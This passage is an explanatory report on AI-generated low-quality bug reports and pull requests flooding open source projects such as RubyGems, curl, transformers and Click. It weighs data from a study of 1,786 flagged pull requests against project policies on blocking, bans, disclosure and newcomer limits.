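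RubyGems, which distributes packages for the programming language Ruby, hadn't received a valid report in months, LeadDev reported in February 2026, according to Marty Haught of Ruby Central. The volume had risen tenfold, and many of the reports looked valid at first glance. Haught said that reviewing 20 to 50 reports in a week could take a full day, up from about 15 minutes. For an eight-hour day, that is 10 to 24 minutes per report, much less than the two hours in Donaldson's example, but the whole day is wasted if none of the reports are valid. Haught was speaking just before kernel developers noticed that their reports had improved, so the reports RubyGems receives may have improved since then too.

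False positives from scanning tools also increase the workload of security teams by 30%, according to the Linux Foundation's *State of AI Impact on Software Security and Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Those teams can adjust or switch off a scanner that is wrong too often, but maintainers have no such control over the AI models that strangers use to report bugs.

### Whether small projects suffer more

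Donaldson worries most about volunteers who maintain small programs, but the survey found that large projects have the heaviest load. Carter adds that people who work alone or in small teams often save time with AI right away.

Both can be true, because large projects receive more slop but small ones have less time to deal with it. Suppose a volunteer has three hours a week for a program and gets one unverified security report a week, which takes two hours to handle. That report takes up 67% of the volunteer's time. A large project whose maintainers have 100 hours a week between them could receive twenty such reports and spend 40% of its time on them.

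Small projects may not receive a report every week. Christopher Robinson estimated that less popular projects received one a month before the increase, Axios reported in March. At that rate, the volunteer would lose about a sixth of the time.

Small projects have another disadvantage. Seth Larson, quoted by RedMonk, was concerned about maintainers who deal with AI-generated reports "in isolation". If they don't know that such reports are common, they may waste a lot of time before they recognise one. The curl team could compare each new report with dozens of earlier ones, which a volunteer receiving their first security report can't do.

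Stormy's Corner's *is ai killing open source software* reports that, among maintainers in general, 60% are unpaid, 60% have considered quitting and 44% cite burnout. According to the blog, maintainers already had these problems when AI added to them. Donaldson's fear that volunteers will leave is therefore plausible, but the figures don't show that AI reports have driven anyone away. A survey of active maintainers would also miss those who have already left.

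### 1,786 pull requests that maintainers called slop

For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose searched 10,000 popular, long-established GitHub projects for pull requests with words such as "slop" or "ai spam" in the title or a label. After removing false matches by hand, they had 1,786 pull requests from July 2024 to July 2026.

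These came from only 76 projects, and two accounted for 42% of the total. Transformers, the AI company Hugging Face's library for running models, had 454, and Click, a library for writing command-line programs in Python, had 291. The study can't show how common slop is, because most maintainers who reject a pull request don't label it as slop. It is more useful for learning what slop looks like.

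Half of the pull requests changed 37 lines or fewer, so the huge rework that took so much of Stoakes's time was unusual. Fewer than 1% of the pull requests got into the code, and maintainers closed half of the rejected ones within about six hours. Even a quick rejection may have taken some effort, which the six hours don't measure because they include the time before anyone looked.

Maintainers often gave no reason for calling a pull request slop. The most common reasons, and some that correspond to burdens in the kernel, were:

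| Reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| No reason given | 439 |
| It breaks the project's AI policy | 141 |
| The changes make no sense to the maintainer | 122 |
| It looks AI-generated | 117 |
| The change has no value | 92 |
| Another open pull request does the same thing | 76 |
| It doesn't fix the problem | 64 |
| It fixes a fault that never occurs, or adds a feature nobody had discussed | 46 |

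Some of these are false positives or duplicates submitted as code. The 117 that only looked AI-generated are weaker evidence of slop, because inexperienced people may have written some of them. Only 4% of the senders protested, but a beginner who gets no explanation may give up rather than protest.

The number of flagged pull requests on GitHub rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May, then stayed about level in June and July. Part of the rise may come from maintainers who had only just started to use the word "slop". At curl, slop had practically disappeared from security reports by spring, but there is no sign that this improvement extended to code contributions. A lack of improvement there would make sense, because a code change is harder to test than a bug report.

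### Closing and blocking

The developers of FastAPI, a Python framework for web services, already have a rule much like Donaldson's. According to Hora and Robbes, the developers state in their guidelines that they refuse low-effort pull requests and may close AI-generated ones and block the accounts that submit them. Axios also mentions projects that ban people who send bad AI-generated reports.

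Raskin and colleagues found 1,074 accounts behind the 1,786 pull requests. Most accounts had sent only one, though the busiest had sent 52. By these figures, blocking each account from a project after its first flagged pull request to that project would have stopped at most 579 of the 1,786, or about a third. If all 76 projects had shared one list of blocked accounts, blocking would have stopped at most 712, or 40%.

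Blocking people who send slop could have stopped up to 156 of the 454 slop submissions at transformers but only 35 of the 291 at Click, where nearly every one came from a different account. These are upper limits because some people send several submissions before anyone reads the first, and a blocked person can open a new account. Blocking is worth doing where it takes a few seconds, but most slop comes from people new to the project.

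### A complete ban

The developers of PostgREST, a program that gives other software access to a database over the web, forbid any contribution made with the help of AI. The developers of the photo manager Immich ask people not to send pull requests generated by a language model, because the discussion they require is "a very inefficient use of our time". Raskin and colleagues mention that Codeberg, a website that hosts open source projects, recently banned such contributions in its terms of service.

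A ban gives maintainers a simple reason to close patches they recognise as AI-generated, without judging their quality. If contributors don't admit to using AI, maintainers have to guess. Maintainers cited an explicit trace, such as an AI tool's signature, in only seven of the flagged pull requests. Click doesn't allow AI at all, yet its 291 flagged pull requests came from 256 accounts. Some may have arrived before the ban, and there might have been more without it, but it plainly hasn't kept people away.

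Banning AI use means losing good work, including work by the project's own developers. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) examined 151 projects whose developers openly used AI and found no general increase in code churn, the amount of code that developers add, change and delete. This finding doesn't support the idea that AI use by itself makes a project's code unstable, though it doesn't prove that the code was good.

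### Disclosure and human understanding

Ghostty, a terminal program, allows AI on strict conditions. Contributors must name the tool and say how much they relied on it. They must also be able to explain their changes without AI. The policy also covers bug reports and discussions, where a person must have reviewed and edited everything the AI wrote. Of the rules described here, this comes closest to what Donaldson wants.

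Hora and Robbes count about half of the policies they found as requiring disclosure of AI use, and 74% as requiring a person to take part in the work and answer for it. The first figure is somewhat high because it includes Electron, a tool for building desktop applications, whose developers only "encourage" disclosure and say they don't use it to police anyone. Other projects ask for disclosure when AI contributed a "significant" part, but let the sender decide what is significant. The developers of the database ClickHouse don't require disclosure because they see AI as a normal tool, like a keyboard.

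Disclosure by itself filters out very little slop. Only 14% of the senders in Raskin and colleagues' data disclosed their use of AI at the start, and another 2% did so after a maintainer asked. Not all of the projects required disclosure, and honest senders may be rarer among rejected pull requests than among accepted ones. But a maintainer can't assume that a pull request without a disclosure was made without AI. Kernel developers concluded the same about their tag.

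As in the kernel, requiring an explanation is easier to enforce, though senders can have a model answer a maintainer's questions. The requirement also disadvantages people who understand the code but write poor English and are afraid to use AI for their replies.

The browser extension Refined GitHub uses a bot for a simpler check. The bot closes pull requests whose description contains no proof of testing, and it may ask for a screenshot or a video. This takes no maintainer time per pull request, and an honest contributor can usually comply in minutes. The check works well for visible changes to a web page but badly for race conditions. A bot that only looks for an image also can't detect a fake one.

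Two thirds of the flagged pull requests linked to an existing issue (a public bug report or request), as many projects ask, so checking only for that link would let most slop through. Some of the people who sent these pull requests had taken over a task that the project had assigned to someone else.

### Limits on newcomers

The transformers developers welcome AI-assisted contributions if the sender has coordinated, limited and verified the work, but they don't accept them from first-time contributors. They also use a bot that flags new accounts and accounts that have copied an unusually large number of projects within 24 hours, which people do before sending pull requests to many places at once.

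The bot can check a sender's profile before anyone reads the code, and unlike a ban, this check doesn't require guessing how the sender wrote the code. So far it accounts for only 12 of the project's 454 flagged pull requests, and maintainers found nearly all of the others themselves. Someone with an older account who sends one bad pull request a week wouldn't trigger it.

Such limits also affect the people AI was supposed to help. In the foundation's survey, 71% of maintainers said that AI makes it easier for newcomers to start contributing, but only 13% said it had improved trust in their community. Raskin and colleagues cite an analysis of 294 projects in which the number of pull requests rose in 2025 while the share accepted fell, especially for people who contributed only once. Slop presumably explains some of that drop, but maintainers may also no longer have the time or inclination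 to trust strangers who send good patches.

Turning newcomers away would be riskier for bug reports, because a newcomer may be the only person who has noticed a vulnerability. The kernel's rule limiting newcomers to one report at first avoids this risk.
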